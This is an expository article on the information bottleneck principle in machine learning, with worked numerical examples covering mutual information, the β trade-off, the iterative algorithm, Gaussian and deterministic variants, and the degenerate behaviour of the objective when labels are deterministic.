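# The information bottleneck principle in machine learning

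## What does it mean to keep only the useful information in an input?

Under the information bottleneck principle, a good summary of an input keeps the information relevant to some target and discards the rest. The principle belongs to information theory, the mathematics of how much a signal conveys. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) named and first formulated it in *The information bottleneck method*. Since the mid-2010s, machine-learning researchers have used it to train neural networks (programs that learn from examples by adjusting many numerical weights) and to argue about why such networks work.

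Speech is a good first example. A telephone-quality digital recording takes 8,000 samples a second at 8 bits each, or 64,000 bits per second. *Speech Technology Progress Based on New Machine Learning Paradigm* (Delić, Perić and colleagues, 2019) compares this with the transcript. People produce 10 to 12 phones (individual speech sounds) per second, and 5 or 6 bits are enough to identify each phone among those in a language, so the text needs only about 50 to 60 bits per second, roughly a thousandth of the recording's rate. Even that may be too high, because it counts the full 5 or 6 bits for sounds that a listener could have guessed. *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, a summary by the French research agency CNRS of a 2019 study of 17 languages, gives about 39 bits per second.

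The transcript is a good summary for someone who wants the words, but it is nearly useless for identifying the speaker because it leaves out the voice. Delić and colleagues estimate that intonation and emphasis bring the rate up to several hundred bits per second, and the speaker's individual characteristics to several thousand. Nobody can tell which of those bits matter from the recording alone. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948), the founding paper of information theory, set this question aside because meaning was irrelevant to the engineering problem of transmitting a message. Tishby and colleagues brought relevance back by adding a second variable, the target to be predicted, which could be the words or the speaker's identity. The useful part of the recording is the part that helps to predict that target.

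### Entropy, KL divergence and mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain a variable is before anyone looks at it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Entropy is in bits when the logarithm is base 2 and in nats when it is natural. One nat is about 1.44 bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because guessing heads is usually right. Witten (2018), in *A Mini-Introduction To Information Theory*, counts the messages that are likely to occur and shows that a long run of N flips compresses to about N × H bits, so 1,000 flips of the biased coin fit into roughly 470 bits. Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known.

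The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two probability distributions over the same outcomes:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x) / q(x)]

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of p from q is the average number of extra bits per outcome needed to encode data from p with a code built for q. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. If the data come from a 90/10 coin and the code assumes a fair one, the divergence is 0.53 bits per flip. If the data come from the fair coin and the code assumes the 90/10 one, it is 0.74 bits, so the order of the two distributions matters.

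Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Suppose a caller answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability, and the listener hears the wrong word one time in ten. The listener has 1 bit of uncertainty before the answer and 0.47 bits after it, so the call conveys 0.53 bits of information. This quantity, the mutual information, is symmetric, since the spoken word carries as much information about the heard word as the heard word carries about the spoken one. It is zero exactly when the two variables are independent.

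That 0.53 has now turned up twice, and for a reason. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, make constant use of an identity that writes mutual information as an average KL divergence:

I(X;Z) = average over x of KL(p(z|x) ‖ p(z))

Here x is the word the caller spoke and z is the word the listener heard. The heard word has a 90/10 distribution given the spoken word, and a 50/50 distribution over many calls. The divergence between these two distributions is 0.53 bits, whichever word the caller spoke. The trainable versions of the bottleneck all start from this form.

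### What a summary can keep

A model's encoder maps an input X to a summary Z, called the representation, and a decoder then predicts the target Y from Z. The encoder, written p(z|x), may be random. It receives only X, so once X is known, also knowing Y doesn't help predict Z. Three variables related in this way form a Markov chain, written Y–X–Z.

One consequence is the data processing inequality:

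I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Y)

Processing an input X into a summary Z cannot add information about the target Y. Witten shows that observing two variables gives at least as much information about a third as observing only one of them, so X and Z together carry at least as much information about Y as Z does alone. But Z comes only from X, so X and Z together carry exactly as much information about Y as X does alone. For example, audio software can make a muffled word easier to hear, but it cannot add evidence about which word it was. The same argument with Y and Z exchanged gives I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Z), so a summary never holds more information about the target than about the input.

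A simplified version of the speech example shows what a good summary looks like. Each recording contains one of two words, spoken by one of four people, and all eight combinations are equally likely. The input has 3 bits of entropy, and the target, which is the word, has 1 bit.

| Representation Z | I(X;Z), bits | I(Z;Y), bits |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the recording | 3 | 1 |
| The word | 1 | 1 |
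| The word, wrong one time in ten | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| The speaker | 2 | 0 |
| The same symbol every time | 0 | 0 |

Achille and Soatto define a representation as sufficient when it keeps all the information that the input has about the target, so that I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y). In the table, the copy and the word are both sufficient. Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun (2023) point out in *To Compress or Not to Compress* that a copy of the input is always sufficient even though copying extracts nothing, so sufficiency alone is a poor standard. A minimal representation is the sufficient one with the smallest I(X;Z), which in the table is the word. If the target is the speaker instead, the minimal representation is the speaker's identity, at 2 bits, and the word has zero information about the target.

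Compressing a sufficient representation also makes it insensitive to irrelevant variation, and nobody has to list that variation in advance. Achille and Soatto call a variable a nuisance if it affects the input but carries no information about the target, as the speaker does when the task is to recognise the word. They prove that a sufficient representation can hold at most I(X;Z) − I(X;Y) bits about any nuisance that reaches it only through the input. This bound is 3 − 1 = 2 bits for the copy, enough to specify the speaker's full identity, and zero for the word.

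Mutual information measures how much information a representation carries, but not how hard that information is to extract. Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, construct pairs of networks that have the same values for both information terms, though one network's output needs only a simple threshold to give the class and the other's needs a much more complicated rule. Any reversible scrambling of Z leaves both columns of the table unchanged, so a simple decoder can perform poorly even on a minimal sufficient representation.

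For most distributions, no short summary of the input keeps all the information about the target. Tishby and colleagues therefore allowed the encoder to be random and to lose some of that information if doing so compresses the input enough. A designer balances compression against information about the target by maximising I(Z;Y) − βI(X;Z), where X is the input, Y is the target, Z is the summary, and β sets the penalty for each bit kept about the input.

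### Overfitting, and the layer as a representation

The usual reason for discarding information is to reduce overfitting. A network learns by reducing its loss, a numerical measure of its errors, on a set of training examples, and it can do so by learning a real pattern or by memorising the examples one by one. Achille and Soatto show that a standard image network can reach high accuracy on a training set with random labels, where there is no pattern to learn. Such a network can do no better than chance on new images. The difference between a model's loss on new data and its loss on the training data is called the generalisation gap. Regularisation narrows this gap, commonly by adding a penalty to the loss. Many penalties act on the weights, for instance by keeping them small, but the bottleneck penalty acts on the representation, as Amjad and Geiger stress. It is meant to prevent memorisation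 by limiting how much detail about each example the representation can keep.

Each layer of a neural network produces a representation of the input. It multiplies the previous layer's output by a matrix of weights, adds an offset, and passes each number through a fixed nonlinear function, called the activation function. Amjad and Geiger cut the network at any chosen layer. Everything up to the cut is the encoder, the numbers at the cut are Z, and everything after it is the decoder. Successive layers form a Markov chain, so by the data processing inequality a later layer never contains more information about the input or the target than an earlier one. In architectures with skip connections, which carry a layer's output past the next layer, individual layers may not form a chain, but the larger blocks still do.

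### Why the encoder needs noise

Once trained, an ordinary network always produces the same Z from the same input, which makes the compression term, I(X;Z), unsuitable for training. Amjad and Geiger prove that with continuous inputs and common activation functions such as the sigmoid and tanh, I(X;Z) is infinite for almost every choice of weights. A real number has infinitely many digits, and a smooth function with no flat stretches preserves information about all of them. With a finite dataset, I(X;Z) is finite, but its slope is zero almost everywhere, so training, which follows the slope of the objective, can't use it to adjust the weights. For example, if the 1,024 recordings in a dataset all get different codes, I(X;Z) is log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, and it stays at 10 bits as the weights change unless two recordings get the same code.

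Adding random noise to Z repairs both faults. Nearby inputs now produce overlapping clouds of codes, so the fine digits drown and only the coarse differences survive. The textbook case is a single number with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution plus independent Gaussian noise:

I(X;Z) = ½ log₂(1 + signal variance / noise variance)

With a signal-to-noise variance ratio of 15, the code carries 2 bits about the input, and with a ratio of 3 it carries 1 bit. As the noise vanishes, the information grows without limit. Training can therefore adjust I(X;Z) smoothly if the network can scale its signal or its noise. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) reports that low levels of noise in every layer barely changed the classification performance of four-layer networks trained on images of handwritten digits.

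### The direction of β

With the objective written as

maximise I(Z;Y) − βI(X;Z)

a larger β means more compression. At β = 0 compression earns nothing. At β = 0.1 the copy in the toy example scores 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 and the word scores 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the word wins. Above β = 1 the best choice is always the constant symbol, because I(Z;Y) can never exceed I(X;Z) and every bit kept costs more than it can earn.

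Papers differ on where they put the multiplier, which causes confusion. Kolchinsky and colleagues (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, put it on the compression term, as above. Tishby and colleagues minimise I(X;Z) − βI(Z;Y), where β = 0 sends every input to a single point and a large β preserves fine detail. Amjad and Geiger use the same form, as do Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020) in their tutorial, *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*. The two multipliers are reciprocals, so a β of 100 in the original convention is a β of 0.01 here. T and L are also common names for the representation Z.

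### Three uses of the principle

Some researchers use the bottleneck as a training penalty, adding a computable stand-in for I(X;Z) to the loss so that the network learns a compressed code. For example, *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) applies such a penalty to networks that first predict human-readable concepts and then derive the label from them.

Others use the principle to describe what networks do even when trained without a compression penalty. In *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015) proposed that a network's layers should ideally become approximate minimal sufficient summaries of the input. In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) reported that training has a short fitting phase, in which I(Z;Y) rises, followed by a long compression phase, in which I(X;Z) falls.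 Later experiments found no compression with some activation functions. In *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) did find it across many architectures, but only after reformulating the objective around synergy, the information that features carry jointly but not individually.

The most ambitious use of the information bottleneck is as a theory of generalisation, which holds that networks do well on new data because they compress. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) summarises the case against this theory, which is that some networks generalise well without visible compression, while others compress and generalise badly. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, discuss a flaw in the classical version, which assumes an encoder fixed in advance, whereas a real encoder is learned from the training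 data. For example, an encoder could memorise the correct word for every training recording and output it. On the training set, its code would carry 1 bit about the input and 1 bit about the target, the same as the ideal summary in the table, but it would be useless on a new recording.

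## What does the information bottleneck optimise, and what do its solutions look like?

Tishby and colleagues started from rate distortion theory, which studies how few bits can describe a signal when some error is acceptable. A code maps each input x to a codeword z, possibly at random. Its rate is the number of bits per input needed to specify the codewords, which approaches I(X;Z) for long runs of inputs. A run of N inputs has about 2^(N·H(X)) likely sequences, and each sequence of codewords can represent about 2^(N·H(X|Z)) of them, so the code needs about 2^(N·I(X;Z)) sequences of codewords.

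The theory also needs a distortion function d(x,z), a number for how badly z represents x. The rate distortion function R(D) is the lowest rate at which the average distortion stays within a limit D:

R(D) = min I(X;Z) over encoders with average d(x,z) ≤ D

The best encoder has a simple form:

p(z|x) = p(z) exp(−s·d(x,z)) / N(x)

Here s is the weight on distortion, and N(x) makes the probabilities for each input sum to 1. Each input goes mostly to codewords that represent it well, with some preference for common codewords.

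Rate-distortion theory requires choosing a distortion function d in advance. For speech transcription, the squared difference between waveforms would be a poor choice, because it would put a whispered "yes" far from a shouted one. Tishby and colleagues argue that choosing a distortion function amounts to choosing which features matter, and that nobody knows the right function for hearing, which depends on the auditory system and on the sounds a person heard early in life. They replaced d with a target variable Y, which requires knowing its joint distribution with the input, p(x,y).

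### The constrained problem and its curve

The problem is to find the encoder that keeps the most information about the target within a budget of R bits about the input:

IB(R) = max I(Z;Y) over encoders with I(X;Z) ≤ R

Asoodeh and Calmon (2020) use this form in *Bottleneck Problems*. One can equally minimise I(X;Z) while holding I(Z;Y) above a threshold. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy point out that Witsenhausen and Wyner had posed nearly the same problem in 1975, as a tool for proving theorems about the information two variables share.

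The bottleneck curve plots IB(R) against R. It starts at zero and, for an input with finitely many values, reaches I(X;Y) at or before R = H(X). The curve is concave, so each additional bit about the input adds no more information about the target than the previous one. It is concave because we can choose between any two encoders by tossing a possibly biased coin and recording the result in Z. This mixture lies on the straight line between the two encoders' points, so the curve cannot fall below that line.

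*On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (Zaidi, Estella Aguerri and Shamai, 2020) gives an exact formula for one case. X and Y are fair coin flips that disagree with probability p, and the best Z is a copy of X with a fraction q of its values flipped. Then I(X;Z) = 1 − h(q) and I(Z;Y) = 1 − h(p(1−q) + q(1−p)), where h is the entropy of a biased coin. With p = 0.1, a perfect copy of X carries 1 bit about X and 0.53 bits about Y. Flipping one value in ten reduces these to 0.53 and 0.32 bits, so Z keeps 60% of the information about Y with roughly half the information about X.

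Tishby and colleagues attached a Lagrange multiplier, β, to the constraint, which turns the problem into the objective given earlier:

I(Z;Y) − βI(X;Z)

On the plot, encoders with equal scores lie on lines of slope β, and the best encoder is where the highest such line touches the curve. Lowering β from 1 towards 0 therefore moves the solution outwards from the origin, and the curve's slope at each solution is β. Varying β cannot trace out a straight stretch of the curve, because every point on it is optimal for the same β. This problem arises when the input fully determines the label.

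Although the bottleneck's encoder is random, Pichler and Koliander (2018) prove in *Information Bottleneck on General Alphabets* that the curve also describes ordinary, non-random codes applied to long blocks. Suppose a fixed function maps a block of n independent inputs to one of at most 2^(nR) codewords. It can preserve at most IB(R) bits per input about the n targets, and good functions on long blocks come arbitrarily close to that limit. They call the result folklore, since others had proved it many times for discrete variables, and their contribution is the proof for variables of any kind. The guarantee applies to blocks, and Asoodeh and Calmon argue that for a single input, measures such as the probability of guessing Y correctly have a clearer meaning than mutual information.

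### Where the KL divergence comes from

The best encoder for a given β follows from calculus. The unknowns are the entries p(z|x) of the encoder, and two other distributions depend on them:

p(z) = Σₓ p(x) p(z|x)

p(y|z) = Σₓ p(y|x) p(x) p(z|x) / p(z)

The formula for p(y|z) relies on the Markov chain Y–X–Z. Now change one entry p(z|x) slightly. With natural logarithms, the two information terms change at these rates:

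∂I(X;Z)/∂p(z|x) = p(x) log [p(z|x) / p(z)]

∂I(Z;Y)/∂p(z|x) = p(x) Σᵧ p(y|x) log p(y|z)

The entries for each x must sum to 1, which adds one more multiplier, λ(x). Setting the total rate of change to zero and dividing by p(x) gives

Σᵧ p(y|x) log p(y|z) − β log [p(z|x) / p(z)] = λ(x)/p(x)

The first term is a KL divergence in disguise:

Σᵧ p(y|x) log p(y|z) = −KL[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|z)] + Σᵧ p(y|x) log p(y|x)

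The last sum does not involve z, so it can join λ(x) in the normalising factor. Solving for the encoder then gives

p(z|x) = p(z) exp(−KL[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|z)] / β) / N(x)

This is the rate distortion solution with 1/β as the weight s and the KL divergence in place of d(x,z). The divergence follows from the requirement to keep information about Y rather than being chosen separately, and Tishby and colleagues regard it as the correct distortion measure for this problem. It measures how much the prediction of Y from the codeword differs from the prediction from the input itself, so inputs that lead to similar predictions end up sharing codewords, however different they look. Its average over inputs and codewords equals the information about Y lost in the encoding, I(X;Y) − I(Z;Y).

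There is a catch. In rate distortion theory d is fixed in advance, whereas here the forecast p(y|z) depends on the encoder, which depends on the forecast. Tishby and colleagues accordingly call the result a formal solution. They find actual encoders by starting from some guess and repeating three updates:

1. p(z|x) ← p(z) exp(−KL[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|z)] / β) / N(x)
2. p(z) ← Σₓ p(x) p(z|x)
3. p(y|z) ← Σₓ p(y|x) p(x) p(z|x) / p(z)

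### What the algorithm guarantees

Each update minimises the same quantity over one of the three tables while the other two stay fixed:

F = I(X;Z) + (1/β) × average KL[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|z)]

F is the sum of two nonnegative terms, so it cannot fall forever and the iterations converge. F is convex in each of its three tables separately but not in all three jointly, and Zaidi and colleagues warn that the iterations may find only a local optimum. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, the equivalent procedure for a fixed distortion measure, reaches the global minimum because its objective is convex in both of its tables jointly.

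If every codeword gives the same forecast, the KL divergence from any input is the same for all codewords, and the first update returns p(z|x) = p(z). An encoder that ignores its input therefore stays that way. Wu, Fischer and colleagues (2019) prove in *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck* that this encoder is a stationary point at every β, including values where much better encoders exist. Strouse and Schwab (2016) note in *The deterministic information bottleneck* that a codeword whose probability reaches zero stays at zero, so the number in use can never grow.

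How much this matters in practice is less clear. Strouse and Schwab say the starting point does not seem to affect the result of the original algorithm. But *Sparse clustering via the Deterministic Information Bottleneck algorithm* (2026), which covers a related method, uses many random starts and keeps the solution with the highest mutual information. Asoodeh and Calmon prove that an optimal encoder never needs more codewords than there are input values, so there is no need to search over the number of codewords.

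### A worked example with four inputs

Suppose the state of the sky, X, is equally likely to be a, b, c or d, and the probability of rain is 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 respectively. Let Y be whether it rains. Y has 1 bit of entropy, which falls to 0.675 bits on average once X is known, so I(X;Y) is 0.325 bits.

Reporting the exact state takes 2 bits. Merging a with b and c with d takes 1 bit, and the probability of rain is then 0.8 given the first codeword and 0.2 given the second. The merged code keeps 0.278 bits of information about the rain, a loss of less than 0.05 bits. The table gives the score I(Z;Y) − βI(X;Z) at three values of β. Its last two rows are random encoders, which the three updates reach at β = 0.2 and β = 0.3 when started from the merged pairs.

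| Encoder | I(X;Z), bits | I(Z;Y), bits | Score at β = 0.02 | Score at β = 0.2 | Score at β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate states | 2 | 0.325 | 0.285 | −0.075 | −0.275 |
| Two merged pairs | 1 | 0.278 | 0.258 | 0.078 | −0.022 |
| Same codeword always | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Soft pairs, from β = 0.2 | 0.79 | 0.246 | 0.230 | 0.088 | 0.009 |
| Soft pairs, from β = 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.071 | 0.025 |

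Among the hard clusterings, which give each input a single codeword, keeping four states rather than two pairs takes 1 extra bit and gains 0.047 bits of relevant information, so it is better only when β is below 0.047. The pairs are better than discarding everything when β is below 0.278, so they are best between 0.047 and 0.278. Above that, the constant clustering is best. No other hard clustering beats these three at any β, although splitting just one of the pairs ties for best at 0.047.

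The soft encoders do better because they can use fractions of a bit. Consider one step of the algorithm at β = 0.2. The forecast from state a is 0.053 bits away from the first codeword's forecast and 1.653 bits away from the second's, a difference of 1.6 bits. Dividing by β gives 8, so the odds in favour of the first codeword are 2⁸, or 256 to 1. For state b the difference is 0.8 bits and the odds are only 16 to 1. The update therefore assigns a to the first codeword with probability 0.996 and b with probability 0.94. Splitting the borderline state b slightly between the codewords lowers I(X;Z) by more than it lowers I(Z;Y). After a few more rounds the probabilities settle at about 0.994 and 0.929.

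In the four-skies example, every KL divergence is finite, so the exponential formula always gives each input some chance of getting any codeword in use. A hard clustering with two or more codewords is therefore never exactly optimal here, though it can come very close at small β.

Soft encoders can beat discarding everything at values of β where no hard clustering can. Take an encoder that emits "wet" with probability 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 for the four states, and "dry" otherwise. It retains 0.0290 bits about the target for 0.0739 bits about the state, a ratio of 0.393, so it beats discarding everything whenever β is below 0.393. A fainter signal, with probabilities 0.6, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.4, has a ratio of 0.398, and the ratio approaches 0.40 as the signal fades towards pure noise. Some soft encoder therefore scores above zero for any β below 0.40, including the range from 0.278 to 0.40, where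 the best hard clustering discards everything.

Wu and colleagues give the general rule that discarding everything stops being optimal when β falls below the largest ratio I(Z;Y)/I(X;Z) that any encoder can reach. That ratio is at least the square of the maximal correlation, which is the highest correlation between any function of X and any function of Y. For the four skies, the squared maximal correlation is the variance of the rain probability divided by the variance of the rain, 0.1/0.25, which gives the same 0.40.

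The rule matters when choosing β, the weight on the compression term, because a model trained with β above the threshold learns nothing. Wu and colleagues trained a neural version of the method to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, with a fifth of the labels flipped. Accuracy stayed at chance until β fell below about 0.31. On ten classes of colour photographs, again with a fifth of the labels wrong, their algorithm predicted a threshold of 0.954, and the networks began to learn at almost exactly that value.

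### Gaussian variables: directions that switch on one by one

Tables of probabilities suit inputs with few possible values. For continuous inputs the same equations hold, but solving them is usually very hard. Chechik, Globerson and colleagues (2005), in *Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables*, found the important exception, in which X and Y are vectors of numbers with a joint Gaussian distribution. The best encoder is then a linear projection plus noise:

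Z = AX + ξ

The noise ξ is Gaussian, independent of X, and has unit variance in every direction. The rows of A point along the eigenvectors vᵢ of the matrix Σₓ|ᵧΣₓ⁻¹, where Σₓ is the covariance of X and Σₓ|ᵧ is the covariance that remains after observing Y. Each eigenvalue λᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and is the share of X's variance along vᵢ that Y leaves unexplained. A direction with λ = 0.1 is highly relevant, since Y accounts for 90% of its variance, while a direction with λ = 1 carries no information about Y.

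β determines which directions the encoder uses. Direction i has zero weight as long as β is at or above 1 − λᵢ. Once β falls below that value the direction switches on, and its weight grows smoothly from zero. While it is on, it contributes

½ log₂ [(1 − β)(1 − λᵢ) / (βλᵢ)] bits to I(X;Z)

½ log₂ [(1 − β) / λᵢ] bits to I(Z;Y)

Chechik and colleagues plot an example with four directions, whose eigenvalues are 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. These directions enter the solution at β = 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 respectively. The formulas give the following values when a new direction is about to enter.

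| β | Directions with nonzero weight | I(X;Z), bits | I(Z;Y), bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.58 | 1.16 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 2.81 | 1.65 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 5.73 | 2.19 |
| towards 0 | 4 | grows without limit | towards 2.49 |

Additional bits about the input soon add much less information about the target. The first 1.58 bits add 1.16 bits about the target, while the 2.92 bits gained between β = 0.3 and β = 0.1 add only 0.54. Both information terms change smoothly, even though the number of directions jumps.

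The encoder starts using another direction before the first reaches its maximum. According to *Intuitive dissection of the Gaussian information bottleneck method* (2025), the second direction enters when the relevant information the first can still gain equals the most the second could ever carry. In the example, the first direction can carry at most 1.66 bits about the target and carries 1.16 bits at β = 0.5, which leaves 0.50 bits to gain. The second direction's maximum is also 0.50 bits, so it enters at this value of β.

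The same directions appear in canonical correlation analysis, a statistical method from 1935 that finds the most strongly correlated projections of two sets of variables. That method does not determine how much weight each projection gets, and its users normally decide how many to keep with a significance test. In the bottleneck, β determines both the number and the weights. This could matter when, for example, a sensor must send its readings over a low-capacity link. The squared correlation for direction i is 1 − λᵢ, so the rule for when a direction switches on is the Gaussian counterpart of the 0.40 in the weather example.

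Chechik and colleagues also show that if the algorithm starts with a Gaussian encoder, every later encoder is Gaussian too, so it only has to update the projection matrix A and the noise covariance Σ. They ran it on a four-dimensional problem from ten random starting points, with β set so that the solution should keep two directions. It reached the correct weights within 20 steps every time.

Sudden changes of this kind also occur with non-Gaussian variables. Tishby and colleagues had already observed that solutions with different numbers of codewords separate at critical values of β, which they compared to phase transitions in physics. *Phase Transitions for the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning* (2020) extends the analysis to general distributions.

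### Penalising the size of the code instead

Strouse and Schwab proposed a variant that replaces I(X;Z) with the entropy of the codewords:

maximise I(Z;Y) − βH(Z)

Strouse and Schwab's deterministic information bottleneck replaces I(X;Z) with H(Z) in the objective. Since H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z|X), this also penalises randomness in the encoder, which the original objective does not. Tishby and colleagues wrote that the entropy of the codebook is normally not the quantity to minimise, because I(X;Z) measures the communication required. Strouse and Schwab answer that people often care about how much storage the representation needs, for example in a memory or a set of cluster labels, and that H(Z) measures this directly.

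In their algorithm the first update becomes a firm choice. Each input goes to the codeword with the highest value of

β log p(z) − KL[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|z)]

The first term favours codewords that already have many inputs, so small clusters tend to disappear. Strouse and Schwab say that running the original algorithm to the end and then rounding each input to its most likely codeword usually gives a worse clustering. They derived the rule as a limit of softer problems and acknowledged that the limit might not solve the variant itself. *Hard Clusters Maximize Mutual Information* (2016) proves that at least one hard clustering is always optimal for the variant. The objective is a convex function of the encoder, so it reaches its maximum over the set of probability tables at a corner, where every probability is 0 or 1.

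For a hard clustering, H(Z) equals I(X;Z), so the earlier calculations for hard clusterings of the four skies still hold. Under the deterministic variant, the exact solution is four separate states below β = 0.047, two pairs up to 0.278, and a single codeword above that. The soft encoder that scored best at β = 0.2 under the original objective has an H(Z) of one bit, so it now scores 0.046, against 0.078 for the pairs.

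Strouse and Schwab compared the two algorithms on synthetic data. They performed about equally well on the original objective, but the deterministic algorithm did much better on the entropy objective and converged with considerably less computation.

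## What changes when the input fully determines the label?

In the weather example, knowing the state of the sky still left some uncertainty about the rain. Most classification datasets have no such uncertainty. Each image usually appears only once, with one label, so H(Y|X) = 0 and I(X;Y) = H(Y), even if the real task is ambiguous. The exceptions are datasets in which several people label the same image and disagree.

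Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk studied this case in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*. Their results concern the exact optimum of the bottleneck objective, so they are unrelated to the infinite mutual information of networks without noise.

### Almost every β gives the same code

With ten equally likely classes, such as the handwritten digits 0 to 9, H(Y) = log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits. I(Z;Y) cannot exceed I(X;Z) or 3.32 bits. When the input determines the label, the bottleneck curve follows these two limits. It rises at 45 degrees to a corner where both information terms equal 3.32 bits, then stays flat. A code that consists of just the label sits at the corner.

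The reason every β between 0 and 1 selects this corner is easiest to see by splitting the information about the input into two parts:

I(X;Z) = I(Z;Y) + I(X;Z|Y)

The last term is whatever the code reveals about the input beyond its label, such as the slant of a handwritten 7. Substituting this into the objective gives

I(Z;Y) − βI(X;Z) = (1 − β) I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z|Y)

The first part is largest when the code identifies the label, and the second part is zero when the code contains no other information. Using the label itself as the code meets both conditions, so no other code can do better. In the table, the copied input is one of 60,000 distinct images, and the third code outputs the label half the time and a blank otherwise.

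| Code | I(X;Z), bits | I(Z;Y), bits | Score at β = 0.1 | Score at β = 0.5 | Score at β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the image | 15.87 | 3.32 | 1.73 | −4.61 | −10.96 |
| The label | 3.32 | 3.32 | 2.99 | 1.66 | 0.33 |
| The label, half the time | 1.66 | 1.66 | 1.49 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Same symbol always | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All codes on the rising segment tie at β = 1, and all codes on the flat segment tie at β = 0, so varying β yields only one useful point. Anyone who wants that point doesn't need to tune β.

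*Source-Side Sufficiency for the Information Bottleneck* (Armstrong, 2026) derives the same result from a more general theorem. If some summary of the input is sufficient for the target, then averaging the encoder over all inputs that share a summary leaves I(Z;Y) unchanged and lowers I(X;Z) by exactly the information the code contained about differences between those inputs. When the input determines the label, the label is such a summary, so the problem reduces to encoding the label.

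### Codes that forget at random

The third code in the table belongs to a family of codes that output the label with probability α and otherwise output a blank. The blank carries no information, so I(Z;Y) = αH(Y). Each code depends on the image only through its label, so I(X;Z) has the same value. Varying α from 0 to 1 therefore covers the whole rising segment, and each code is optimal for its level of compression.

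These codes are poor representations, because they compress only by discarding the label at random. A designer might hope that tighter compression would instead merge similar classes, such as border collies with golden retrievers, or teapots with coffeepots. Such groupings are on the curve, because any code that sorts the labels into groups has I(X;Z) = I(Z;Y). For the same reason, a grouping that puts border collies with teapots is also on the curve, and at the same point if its groups have the same sizes.

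Codes at the same point on the information plane can differ even in accuracy. If ten digits are equally likely, a code that gives only which of two groups of five the digit belongs to carries 1 bit about both the input and the label. A code that outputs the label a random 30% of the time, and a blank otherwise, also carries about 1 bit about each. The best guess is right 20% of the time with the first code and 37% of the time with the second.

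The deterministic variant of the bottleneck rules out the random blanks because it penalises randomness in the code. It still does not distinguish sensible groupings from senseless ones, and it still selects the corner for every β between 0 and 1.

### Layers of an accurate classifier

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby proposed that the layers of a trained network spread out along the bottleneck curve, with later layers compressing the input more and keeping less information about the label. They demonstrated this on an artificial task with noisy labels. Kolchinsky and colleagues prove that this spread cannot occur in a classifier that makes no errors.

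The proof uses Fano's inequality, which limits how uncertain the label can be, given a layer's output, if a classifier reading that output is rarely wrong:

H(Y|Z) ≤ h(e) + e log₂(K − 1)

Here e is the error rate, K is the number of classes and h is the entropy of a biased coin. If e = 0, the last layer leaves no uncertainty about the label, so it carries all 3.32 bits of information about it. Earlier layers carry at least as much, by the data processing inequality, and no layer can carry more than H(Y), so I(Z;Y) is the same for every layer. With an error rate of 1%, the right-hand side is 0.11 bits, so I(Z;Y) can differ between layers by at most that much.

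Later layers may still hold less information about the input than earlier ones, which would place them further left on the flat segment. The theorem does not establish whether training produces this compression. It requires the error rate and the information terms to refer to the same data, which can be the training set, where large networks often reach zero error.

### Squaring the compression term

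To reach the rest of the curve, Kolchinsky and colleagues square the compression term:

maximise I(Z;Y) − βI(X;Z)²

On the rising segment, a code with r bits on both axes scores r − βr². This is largest at r = 1/(2β), so changing β now moves the solution along the segment. With ten classes, β = 0.25 gives 2 bits and β = 0.5 gives 1 bit, while any β below 0.15 gives the corner. The method also works when the bottleneck curve is not made of straight segments, and it finds every point that the original objective finds, but at a different β. The value of β now depends on the unit of information, so a β chosen for bits has to be rescaled for nats.

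*The Convex Information Bottleneck Lagrangian* (Rodríguez Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2019) shows that squaring is one of many choices that work. The penalty can be βu(I(X;Z)) for any function u that is increasing and strictly convex, meaning that its slope keeps growing. At the solution, the slope of the bottleneck curve equals β times the slope of u. If the input determines the label, the curve's slope is 1 all the way up to the corner, so one can calculate in advance the β that gives a desired level of compression.

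With their shifted exponential, u = exp(η(I(X;Z) − r*)), the choice of β barely matters. For η = 200 and a target r* of 2 bits, the theory predicts 1.974 bits at β = 1 and 1.963 bits at β = 8. A penalty this steep acts almost like a hard limit on I(X;Z), but it is useless for drawing the whole curve because nearly every β gives the same point. A function that is too close to a straight line brings back the original problem.

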